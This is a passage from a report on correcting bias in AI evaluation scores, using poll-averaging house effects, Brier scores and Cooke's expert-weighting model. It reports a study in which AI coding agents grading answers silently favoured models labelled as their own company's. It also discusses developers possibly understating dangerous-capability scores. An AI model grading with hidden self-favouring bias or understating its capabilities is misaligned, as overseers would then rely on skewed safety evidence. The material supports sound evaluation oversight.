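A workable rule is to shrink the source correction as outsiders become able to check more of the work. The correction is *u* × *d*, where *d* is how far this kind of source usually leans and *u* is the share of that lean that could remain hidden after the available checks. The values of *u* in this table are judgements, and a regulator could reasonably choose others.

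| What outsiders can check | Value of *u* |
|---|---|
| Only the headline score | 1 |
| A full description of the setup | 0.75 |
| The code, the tasks and the logs of the reported runs | 0.5 |
| The logs of every run, with evidence that none are missing | 0.1 |
| A matching result from someone without the tie who reran the test | 0 |

Suppose a developer reports 48% on a set of hacking tasks with a threshold of 50%, and developers' scores on such tests are usually 6 points too low. If the developer publishes only the score, the corrected figure is 54%. If it also publishes the code and the logs of the reported runs, the corrected figure is 51%, still over the threshold. If it publishes a complete record of every run, the corrected figure is 48.6%, which is under the threshold. A developer near a threshold can therefore gain a lot by opening its records.

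The reader should choose *u* for each report rather than for each organization. Staufer and colleagues scored four Google DeepMind documents from 2024 for how fully they described the evaluations, and the averages ranged from 0.56 to 1.44 out of 2. The study covered 20 reports from several developers and outside evaluators, and 17 of them gave no information about how the evaluators were chosen or paid. If a developer removes evidence from an outside evaluator's report, the public should use a higher *u* than a regulator who has read the full version.

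The rule applies to single scores. The claim that a model is safe enough to release also depends on which tests the developer chose to run and report, and rerunning the published tests can't correct for that choice. As with Tamiflu, a reader can accept every score in a system card and still adjust for the source when judging the card's overall conclusion.

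## Estimating each evaluator's consistent lean, as poll averages do

The source correction *u* × *d* needs a value for *d*, a source's usual lean, which the medical studies can't provide for test scores. Poll averagers can estimate this kind of lean because polling firms that survey the same race in the same week regularly get different results. Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's forecasting site, measures each firm's house effect, or usual distance from the other firms, and subtracts part of it. A reader could treat AI evaluators similarly, up to a point.

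### Separating the lean from the truth

House-effect corrections start from a simple model of any published result:

reported score = true value + house effect + random error.

The true value depends only on the AI model under test, the house effect depends only on the evaluator, and the random error is different for every result. Suppose evaluators P, Q and R run the same hacking test on three models and report these percentages:

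| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | House effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator P | 46 | 56 | 66 | 56 | +3 |
| Evaluator Q | 41 | 50 | 62 | 51 | −2 |
| Evaluator R | 42 | 53 | 61 | 52 | −1 |
| Average | 43 | 53 | 63 | 53 | 0 |

P's scores average 3 points above the overall mean, so P's house effect is +3. Subtracting the house effects brings the results close together. For Model 2, scores of 56, 50 and 53 become 53, 52 and 54, and the remaining differences are random error.

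We can't estimate an evaluator's lean without other evaluators' results to compare. If only P had tested Model 2, its 56% could come from a true value of 56% and no lean, or from a true value of 50% and a lean of 6 points. Most published AI scores come from a single evaluator.

Evaluators' tests have to overlap, though not every evaluator has to test every model. Suppose P had tested only Model 3 and Q only Model 1. Their scores of 66% and 41% wouldn't show how their leans differ, because Model 3 may simply be better. But R tested both models. P is 5 points above R on Model 3, and Q is 1 point below R on Model 1, so P seems to lean about 6 points higher than Q. This indirect estimate is less reliable than the full table's estimate of 5 points, because it includes the random errors of four single scores.

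Even the full table doesn't determine the overall level of the true values. Adding 5 points to every true value and subtracting 5 from every house effect would fit the reported scores equally well. Fixing the level requires an anchor, meaning an outside truth or agreed reference. The table uses the evaluators' own average. If everyone instead accepted a careful retest in which Model 2 scored 58%, P would lean 2 points too low rather than 3 too high, and Q and R would lean 7 and 6 points too low. With a threshold of 55%, Model 2 is below it when the anchor is the evaluators' average and above it when the anchor is the retest. P leans 5 points higher than Q under either anchor.

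Professional forecasters have the same difficulty. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (Han, Gelman and Vehtari, 2026) describes the model behind *The Economist*'s election forecasts. The model has separate terms for the polling firm, the interview method and the population surveyed, and forecasters start by assuming that each kind of effect averages zero. Han and colleagues write that an error common to a whole election cycle "would not be identifiable from polling data alone".

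### Anchors for polls

The best benchmark for a poll is the election result. Bon, Ballard and Baffour (2019) used it in *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* to estimate firms' house effects from 1,905 state polls in four presidential elections. Even this benchmark is imperfect, because voters can change their minds between the poll and the vote. Tierney and Volfovsky (2022) warn in *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* that the usual models of polling error are extremely sensitive to that time gap. The result also comes too late to correct that election's polls.

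During a campaign, poll averagers assume that some group of firms has no lean on average. Silver Bulletin gives firms with better ratings more influence over this reference point, which it calls "true north". For the generic ballot, a question about which party people want in Congress, it excludes polls with partisan sponsors from the reference point. It calculates an average, measures each firm's distance from it, adjusts the polls, and repeats these steps until the results stop changing.

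The choice of reference group would matter even more for AI. Developers run most of the evaluations in their own system cards, so if a reader assumed that the average lean of all published scores was zero, that zero point would be close to the developers' own results. Independent evaluators would then appear to be the ones that lean. As pollsters do, the reader should leave interested parties out of the reference group and limit the influence of any evaluator that publishes very many results.

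A firm's lean can also be estimated from past elections. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (Branstetter, Chian and colleagues, 2024) adjusted each firm's polls by its average lean in earlier races. This works only if the lean is stable, but in the paper's data, state polls leaned Republican in 2008 and 2012 and Democratic over the following decade. The polling site FiftyPlusOne uses history more cautiously. A firm's past lean makes up at most about a fifth of the estimate for House races and a tenth for Senate races, and each older election cycle counts half as much as the one after it.

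The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a hard test for these anchors. Polls had underrated Donald Trump in three presidential elections in a row, and pollsters worried mainly about missing Republicans again, according to *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016* (Rothschild, 2026). This time the polls underrated Democrats. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) reports that final polls put Democrats about 9 points ahead in the House vote, and that they were on course to win by about 14. A forecaster who had taken 3 points off the Democratic lead to allow for past misses would have been wrong by about 8 points instead of 5.

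Adjusting toward the average could also have made a poll less accurate. AtlasIntel's final poll had Democrats ahead by 14.1 points, when Silver Bulletin's average was 8.9. On that poll alone, AtlasIntel seemed to have a house effect of about 5 points, and fully correcting for it would have moved one of the year's most accurate polls to the average.

### Small samples and campaign polls

A lean measured from a few results may be mostly luck, so averagers subtract only part of it until they have more evidence. For a firm with *n* polls, FiftyPlusOne subtracts *n*/(*n* + 5) of the measured lean. It also allows a firm to lean differently in a particular race, but subtracts only *n*/(*n* + 20) of that extra difference.

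| Number of polls | Share of the firm's overall lean kept | Share of its extra lean in one race kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 5% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% |
| 20 | 80% | 50% |
| 50 | 91% | 71% |

These formulas have a statistical basis. Suppose that house effects follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation *t*, and that one poll's random error has standard deviation *s*. The best share to keep is then

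*n* / (*n* + *s*²/*t*²).

A constant of 5 is appropriate when the random error of one poll is a little over twice the size of a typical house effect. If evaluator P's three tests were polls, FiftyPlusOne would keep three eighths of P's 3-point lean and subtract about 1.1 points. Nobody has yet worked out the right constant for AI evaluations. It would be larger for noisy tests and smaller where evaluators' leans really differ a lot.

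FiftyPlusOne is sceptical of a lean that appears in only one race, because a polling firm that favours one party tends to do so everywhere. That assumption is probably wrong for AI developers, whose interest changes with the purpose of the test. If a developer's lean were +5 on the advertised tests and −5 on the safety tests, the average would be zero and the reader would correct nothing. Estimating the two leans separately would be better, even though each estimate would be based on fewer results.

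Poll averages make a separate adjustment for polls that campaigns pay for and release, because a campaign has a reason to publish the ones that flatter its candidate. For the generic ballot, Silver Bulletin starts by assuming that a partisan poll leans about 1.7 points toward its sponsor and that a nonpartisan poll has no lean. Its method for individual races in the 2026 midterms puts the historical lean of partisan polls at about 4 points. FiftyPlusOne found a lean of about 2 points, shifts the polls back by that much, and gives them roughly half the usual weight. The estimates of 2 and 4 points may be consistent, because the same lean would be twice as large if Silver Bulletin measured the margin between two candidates and FiftyPlusOne measured support for one.

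*The Economist*'s model takes a slightly different approach that would suit AI well. As Han and colleagues describe it, the 2024 version adds an amount to polls with Democratic sponsors and subtracts the same amount from polls with Republican sponsors. The amount can't be negative, so the forecasters decide in advance which direction a sponsor's interest pushes a poll and use the polls to estimate how far. A reader of AI evaluations could start by assuming a small lean in the direction the interest record suggests, which later evidence can override.

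Silver Bulletin also treats some firms as partisan even though they present themselves as neutral. It does this with Trafalgar Group and Rasmussen Reports because, it says, both have worked with Republican campaigns on some surveys without fully disclosing it. Readers could reasonably stop assuming that an AI evaluator is neutral if it hid a developer's payment.

### Errors that every firm shares

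Correcting for house effects does not remove bias that all pollsters share. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) separated shared bias from other errors in 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 state elections between 1998 and 2014. The typical error was 3.5 points, about twice what most published margins of error imply. Those margins usually include only the chance variation in who is sampled. For a 2012 poll of 609 people in Tennessee, an example that *Survey Statistics* (2026) takes from the data, that variation gives a standard error of about 2 points.

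Much of the extra error was shared by all polls of the same election. The average shared bias was 2.1 points in Senate races, 2.3 in governor's races and 1.2 in presidential races. These figures are for one candidate's share of the vote, so the error in the margin between two candidates is about twice as large. If each poll in a Senate race has 3 points of independent random error, averaging 20 polls reduces that error to 0.7 points, but the 2.1 points of shared bias remain.

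Over the whole period, the errors centred on zero, favouring neither party. Shared bias changed direction from one election to another, so no fixed correction could have removed it. When a state's polls overrated a party's candidate for governor, they also tended to overrate its Senate candidate, with a correlation of 0.45.

Shared bias often comes from a rule that every firm follows. Unusually many voters were undecided before the 2016 election, about 5% in the final week compared with 2.7% in 2004. Firms and averagers usually split them between the candidates, evenly or in proportion to existing support. Bon and colleagues found that bias was much larger in 2016 than in the three previous presidential elections, and undecided voters accounted for a sizeable part of the increase. AI graders follow a similar rule when they count a refusal as a failure at the task. If a determined user could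 get past the refusals, every evaluator who follows that rule will understate the danger, and comparing their scores won't reveal the error.

Morris reports that Democrats beat the final 2026 polling averages by 3.5 points on average, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points since 1998. They did better than the polls in 18 of 22 Senate races. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, agrees that the polls got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' lead. Morris attributes most of the miss to firms' models of who will vote, which seem to have done worst where they relied most on past voting. Morris's evidence that the samples themselves were sound comes partly from Morris's own poll, which was more accurate than most, so an independent check would be welcome.

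Individual firms still differed a lot. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five national pollsters' final surveys in six close Senate races. Average errors ranged from 2.10 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, and every miss of more than 5 points understated the Democrats. A ranking by average error can't show how to correct a firm's results, because it ignores the direction of each error. A firm that alternately overstated each party by 6 points would have an average error of 6 points but no consistent lean.

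Pollsters can create shared bias by herding, which means adjusting or withholding a result because it is too far from everyone else's. Branstetter and colleagues list herding among the reasons that polls miss. Herding makes house effects look small and the average look reliable. Results that agree too closely are a warning sign. Twenty honest polls of 800 people each would usually differ by 6 or 7 points from lowest to highest, even if no firm had a lean. If all twenty fell within 2 points of each other, some firms would probably have been herding.

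AI evaluators could herd without meaning to. An outside evaluator whose score is well below the developer's published score will suspect a mistake in its own setup, and may keep correcting it until the two match. An evaluator can guard against this by committing to its settings before it sees the developer's score and by publishing its first result along with the final one.

### Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond

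Epoch AI has published a comparison that suits this method. It took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the reported score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, with the score from its own run. Mistral had published no score, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that Mistral had endorsed. These are the other seven models:

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Epoch AI's standard error |
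|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI tested each gap separately, found that chance could explain them all, and concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. But each test could detect only gaps of about 4 to 6 points or more. If every developer had overstated its score by 2 points, there would still have been roughly a 40% chance that none of the seven tests detected it.

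Treating developers as one house makes a smaller lean easier to detect. The seven gaps average +1.1 points, with a standard error of about 1.0 (the square root of the sum of the seven squared standard errors, divided by seven), so the 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to +3.1. This makes an average overstatement of more than about 3 points unlikely, which the separate tests could not do, but it doesn't show that developers overstate their scores. Including Mistral would lower the average to +0.7.

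Standard errors of 2 to 3 points should also make the gaps scatter by at least 2.7 points, but they scatter by only 1.0. Chance alone would produce so little scatter less than 1% of the time. The reason could be that the developer and Epoch AI used the same 198 questions. Most of the standard error comes from the choice of questions, because a different set might have suited the model better or worse. With the same questions, this error affects both scores equally and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Herding is also possible, but it is a less ordinary explanation and there is no evidence of it here.

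If that explanation is right, a standard error of 1.0 is too large for this purpose. Calculating it from the scatter of the gaps gives about 0.4 and an interval from +0.2 to +2.1, which excludes zero. Developers would then have a small but real lean. Seven gaps are too few to be confident about their scatter, so we can't tell from the table which calculation is better.

Results for each question could settle it. Suppose that a developer reports 86% and Epoch AI gets 85%, from one run each. Treated as separate samples, the scores have a difference of 1 point with a standard error of 3.5. Now suppose the records show that the model was right only in the developer's run on 3.5% of the questions, and right only in Epoch AI's run on 2.5%. The difference is still 1 point, but its standard error is

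√((0.035 + 0.025 − 0.01²) / 198) = 1.7 points,

because the questions on which the runs agreed no longer add any uncertainty. Over seven models like this one, pairing would cut the standard error of the average from 1.3 to 0.7.

These figures don't justify ranking the developers. Meta's gap for Llama was the largest, at +2.8, and DeepSeek's was slightly negative, but the gaps vary less than we would expect from random error. Shrinkage therefore moves every developer's estimated lean to the group average.

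The comparison uses Epoch AI's own score as the baseline, so, as Epoch AI notes, it would not capture a systematic bias in Epoch AI's method. Developers may know better settings for their models, in which case a gap of 1 point would be Epoch AI's error. A reader could still use about +1 as a starting value for *d* on well-known public tests that anyone can rerun. The figure should not be used for tests of dangerous capabilities, where developers have an interest in lower scores.

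### Automated graders as houses

Many evaluators now have an AI model grade other models' answers, and a grader can have a house effect, as a polling firm can. For example, it might favour models from the company that built it.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving coding agents a spreadsheet of answers to score. One model had written all the answers, but the labels attributed them to different models, so any consistent difference in scores between labels had to come from the grader. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored answers labelled as Claude's higher than those labelled as GPT-4o's. OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Both gave higher scores to answers labelled as coming from more capable models, and mostly gave no sign of having used the labels. Telling the agents to rate fairly removed the bias in Claude Code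 but not in Codex. Deleting the labels would be simpler, though a grader might still recognize the style of its own company's models.

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) looked for the same bias in a working test of whether AI agents avoid risky actions. Three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google graded each action as safe or unsafe, and the majority decided. For four tested models that came from the same company as one of the graders, they replaced that grader with one from DeepSeek and recounted the votes. The share of actions graded safe changed by at most 2.0 points, and every 95% interval for the change included zero. The closest models in the leading and open-weight groups were 12.9 points apart, so a 2-point bias could not explain the gap between the groups.

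This is more reassuring about the panel than about each grader alone, because one grader's vote can change the outcome only when the other two disagree. If they disagree on 20% of the answers, a grader that leans 10 points toward its own company on those answers will move the panel's result by only 2 points. A safety test with a single grader could therefore have a much larger bias than this panel. The replacement grader may also have a lean, in which case the swap measures the difference between the two leans.

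Human judgements can serve as the baseline. People labelled 84 of the actions as safe or unsafe, and a larger panel of five AI graders matched their verdict on 66 of them, or 79%. That figure doesn't show which way the graders erred. Correcting a grader requires knowing how many unsafe actions it called safe and how many safe actions it called unsafe. If the graders had wrongly called 12 actions safe and 6 unsafe, they would have overstated the share of safe actions by 6 in 84, or about 7 percentage points.

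### What can stand in for an election

AI safety has no election day. No count ever arrives to show what share of a set of hacking tasks a model could really have done, or how dangerous it was when its developer released it. Readers have to use weaker anchors:

| Anchor | What it can correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed rerun of some tasks with much more effort | Evaluators' scores on that test | The model may be capable of still more |
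| Human labels on a sample of answers | Automated graders | People disagree too, and labelling is slow |
| A model whose ability is already known, sent to every evaluator | An evaluator's whole procedure | It may not resemble the newest models |
| The average of evaluators without a stake | Differences between evaluators | It misses any bias they share |
| Later tests and real incidents | Older evaluations | They come late and mostly reveal scores that were too low |

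The agreed rerun is probably the most practical option for a regulator. The regulator could choose 50 tasks that several evaluators have already used, pay for better tools and a larger computing budget, and have people check the successes for cheating. The difference between each evaluator's results and the rerun's, after shrinkage, would then be that evaluator's lean on that kind of test. Developers and outside evaluators should agree on the rules before anyone sees the results, because whoever designs the rerun sets the baseline for measuring everyone else.

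A model of known ability would be a better test of the evaluators. Someone could train a model to solve about 40 of 100 tasks, confirm this with repeated runs, and send it to each evaluator without revealing the number. An evaluator that reported 30% would have a measured lean of −10 points, at least for that model. This method would also reveal a mistake that every evaluator makes. But a weak setup might lower the score of a model trained this way only slightly, while lowering a more capable model's score a lot.

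A higher score later with better tools shows that an earlier one was too low, but a second low score doesn't confirm the first. The absence of incidents is also weak evidence, because safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried to misuse the model.

A steady lean does less harm when the reader wants to measure change. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note that a constant bias cancels out when tracking a candidate's support over time. Similarly, an evaluator that always scores models 10 points too low will still report a 15-point improvement correctly, as long as it keeps the same setup and the lean doesn't grow with the models' abilities. But a threshold is a fixed level, so a regulator deciding whether a model has crossed it still needs an anchor to correct for the lean.

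## Scoring evaluators on past predictions

Subtracting a house effect works for test scores, but many of the claims that matter most to a regulator aren't scores. An evaluator may write that a model probably can't help a novice make a weapon, or a developer may say that it expects to cross a threshold next year. Readers can check later whether such claims came true, and after enough of them the evaluator has a track record. Unlike an interest record, a track record doesn't depend on guessing anyone's motives.

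### Making a claim checkable

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI systems" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to turn this into a claim that somebody could mark right or wrong in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

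Redwood Research inferred from Anthropic's description that the systems it predicted could run AI research without human help, do nearly all the remote work of a typical scientific laboratory, and do the vast majority of remote office jobs. The prediction fails if AI systems obviously can't do any of these things by the start of July 2027. Anthropic didn't give a probability, so Redwood Research inferred one from its wording. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, while "pretty well on track" might mean only 25%. Redwood Research chose about 50% for Anthropic and gave 6% as its own estimate.

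A narrower prediction was no easier to judge. Amodei had said that AI would be writing 90% of code at some point between June and September 2025. Redwood Research thought that this hadn't happened but called the situation "somewhat complicated". A judge would have to decide whose code counts and whether to include single-use scripts.

Forecasters who grade their own predictions also have to choose how to combine the results. The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, in April 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same group, put actual progress on the scenario's numerical predictions at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. That figure comes from averaging within categories first. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group preferred the category figure because seven of the 15 predictions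 concerned computing power. That is a sensible reason, and the choice made the group's own forecast look worse, but another forecaster could pick whichever method gives the highest score.

One prediction in the scenario had two possible baselines. METR's time horizon for 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the group's forecasting model, but at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph it had published, which contained an error. A judge should use the published version, because otherwise forecasters could reinterpret their predictions after seeing the results.

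The wording, deadline, judge and scoring rule should be in writing before anyone knows the outcome. The judge also shouldn't compete. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland stayed anonymous on the leaderboard of a public survey of AI forecasts because he decided the outcomes and chose the scoring method.

### Calibration and the Brier score

To check calibration, a reader can collect every forecast that an evaluator made with about 80% confidence and count how many came true. If far fewer than 80% did, that suggests overconfidence. But well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If 30% of new models cross some threshold, an evaluator who gives every model a 30% chance of crossing it will be well calibrated but won't help readers tell which models are dangerous.

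The Brier score also rewards telling them apart. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all forecasts, and lower is better. Suppose two evaluators each forecast whether five models will cross a threshold:

| Model | Outcome | Evaluator X said | X's score | Evaluator Y said | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
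| 1 | Crossed (1) | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 2 | Did not (0) | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 3 | Crossed (1) | 70% | 0.09 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 4 | Did not (0) | 80% | 0.64 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 5 | Crossed (1) | 90% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.158 | | 0.196 |

Both evaluators did better than the 0.25 they would have scored by predicting 50% every time. X scored better than the other evaluator because it made bolder predictions, even though one confident mistake accounts for most of its total.

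Squaring the difference makes honesty the best strategy. If an event's true chance is *p* and the evaluator says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The evaluator controls only (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The rest, *p*(1 − *p*), depends on how uncertain the event is.

Easy questions make an evaluator's record look better than it is. An evaluator who forecasts only events with a 5% chance, and says 5% each time, will average a Brier score of 0.0475 (lower is better), while an equally good evaluator who forecasts events with even odds will average 0.25. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) grades 59 of the report's own forecasts as 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses, a hit rate of 53%, or 59% with half credit for partial hits. It adds that "predicting that nothing unusual happens would score well and say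 nothing". A reader can avoid this problem by comparing evaluators only on questions that both answered, or by comparing each one with a simple rule such as "nothing will change".

Vague probabilities also make predictions hard to score. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by July 2027, the 50% assumed for Anthropic will score 0.25 and Redwood Research's 6% will score 0.004. If it has arrived, the scores will be 0.25 and 0.88. But if Anthropic's words meant 70%, its score if powerful AI hasn't arrived would be 0.49, and if they meant 25%, it would be only 0.06.

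### Cooke's classical model

The Brier score suits yes-or-no events, but safety agencies often need to estimate a quantity, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt. In the 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, which scores experts on their estimates of quantities and gives more weight to the experts who score better. Governments and international bodies have used it for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and food-borne disease.

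The organizer first asks the experts questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the organizer does or soon will. For example, one question in an American study of food-borne illness was how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200). Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, judging that the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low one, 50% below the middle one and 95% below the high one.

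Next, the organizer counts where the true answers fell. Over ten questions, a calibrated expert should see about half an answer below the low figure, 4.5 on each side of the middle one, and half an answer above the high one. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much as the real expert did. If *sᵢ* is the share of answers in each of the four ranges, *pᵢ* the expected share and *n* the number of questions, the organizer calculates

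2*n* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

and looks up that probability in a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom. Two invented experts show how steeply the score falls:

| | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected in ten questions | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

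An expert could be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the method also has an information score. It measures how concentrated the expert's ranges are compared with an even spread of probability over the plausible values. Doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the expert's 90% range.

Finally, the organizer multiplies each expert's calibration and information scores, gives zero weight to experts whose calibration is below a cutoff, and scales the remaining weights to add up to 100%. The organizer chooses the cutoff that makes the weighted combination score best on the known questions. Even without a cutoff, A gets more than 99% of the weight if A's information score is 1 and B's is 2.

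In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) argue against averaging Brier-type scores. Someone who says 50% before every toss of a coin gets the same average after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, although 100 heads would show that the forecasts were badly calibrated. This is a fair objection to judging a forecaster by one average alone, but a weaker objection to comparing forecasters, because one who noticed that the coin always came up heads would have scored close to zero, the perfect score.

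### Performance weights against equal weights

The alternative to performance weights is to give every expert the same weight. Colson and Cooke compared the two methods on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better in all but one study when tested on the same questions used to set them, but that test is unfair. A fairer test uses about 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. On that test, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by luck about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of them.

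Performance weighting won because it produced narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights, so it was slightly less well calibrated but much more informative. That may be a good trade for an engineer, but a regulator who mainly fears being confidently wrong about a dangerous model might prefer equal weights.

Performance weighting accounts for only a small part of the 65% improvement in plain accuracy that Cooke and colleagues report. They compared it with averaging the experts' middle figures, which produced a typical error 1.65 times as large. That average's error was also 1.46 times as large as the error from combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights, so most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and combining them properly. Performance weighting reduced the remaining error by only a little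 over a tenth.

Critics have tested Cooke's classical model by leaving out one question at a time, setting the weights from the others and predicting the missing answer. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies. The advantage was no longer significant when they expanded the sample to 40 for *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009).

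Cooke replies that leaving out one question is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin comes up heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight, which makes the combined chance of tails 50%. Removing one tail from the record makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the combined chance of tails drops to 32%, and the method then has to predict the tail that was removed. The bias is real, though it should matter less when there are many questions. However, Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the most favourable tests of it, the kind of allegiance that worries psychotherapy researchers.

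A different test avoids the argument about held-back questions. If experts differed only by luck, shuffling answers at random among a panel's members wouldn't tend to change the panel's average calibration score. Cooke and colleagues shuffled each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies, so some experts really are better than others. About three quarters of the 530 experts failed a standard test of calibration, so an equally weighted average includes a lot of poor judgement.

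It is harder to be sure which experts are good. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 questions. When the researchers used 13 of the questions to weight the experts, eight experts got some weight for at least one choice of the 13. For seven of those eight, the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which questions the researchers had picked.

### How many questions it takes

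Suppose that two evaluators have answered the same questions, that their average Brier scores differ by 0.05, and that the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.25. After *n* questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.25/√*n*. The usual standard for ruling out luck is a gap of 1.96 standard errors, which requires

*n* = (1.96 × 0.25 / 0.05)² ≈ 96 questions.

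Even with 96 questions, the better evaluator has only about a 50% chance of passing the test, because if the true gap is 0.05, the measured gap will be smaller about half of the time. An 80% chance requires about 196 questions. A short record can't rank several decent forecasters, but it can identify a very bad one, because a gap of 0.10 would need only 24 questions to reach 1.96 standard errors.

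The outcomes of questions about AI also tend to be correlated. If progress is faster than expected, an evaluator who predicted fast progress beats one who predicted slow progress on every benchmark that year. When the differences between two evaluators' scores on any two questions have a correlation of *r*, *n* questions provide as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, 96 questions are equivalent to about nine independent ones. Adding more benchmarks from the same year would never bring that number above ten, so a useful record has to cover several years and different subjects.

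Readers can shrink the measured gaps between evaluators toward zero, as poll averagers do with house effects. If the true gaps are typically about 0.05, the shrinkage constant is (0.25/0.05)² = 25. After ten independent questions, a reader should count only 10/(10 + 25), or 29%, of the measured gap.

### Claims by AI evaluators that a reader can score

| Claim | How to check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
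| Models will reach a given benchmark score by a given date | The best published score with a named setup | Setups change, and somebody has to run the test |
| A developer's models will cross a threshold by a given date | The developer's announcement | The developer controls the announcement and can rewrite the threshold |
| This model is not capable of a given task | A later test of the same model with better tools | A later test can overturn the verdict but not confirm it |
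| AI makes staff a given amount more productive | A randomized trial | Trials are slow and expensive |

"Not capable" verdicts need the most care to score. Checking one requires retesting the same model, as Google did when it reran Meta's hacking tests, because a newer model's success doesn't show that the older one was capable. Few people retest old models, so an evaluator who always writes "not capable" may have a clean record only because no one has checked. It helps to note how many of an evaluator's verdicts have been rechecked.

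*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that could supply more questions, including the number of researchers a company employs, how they spend their time, and the share of research spending that goes on equipment rather than people. It proposes them to track how far AI has automated AI research, but evaluators could also forecast next year's figures. The agreed rerun that can serve as an anchor for house effects would provide questions sooner. If every evaluator gave a low, a middle and a high figure for each result before the rerun started, the reader would have Cooke-style questions with answers in weeks.

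### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

The largest set of recent results comes from a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
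|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

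Forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks and much worse on money and public opinion. They missed on Cybench, where many of those who explained their forecasts thought developers would avoid reporting high hacking scores because such scores would attract scrutiny. Developers reported them anyway. Assuming that developers always withhold results when reporting them is against their interest would lead to the same mistake.

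The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rose. The Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time, though three questions are too few to draw much of a conclusion. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework during the year, so nobody could score that forecast.

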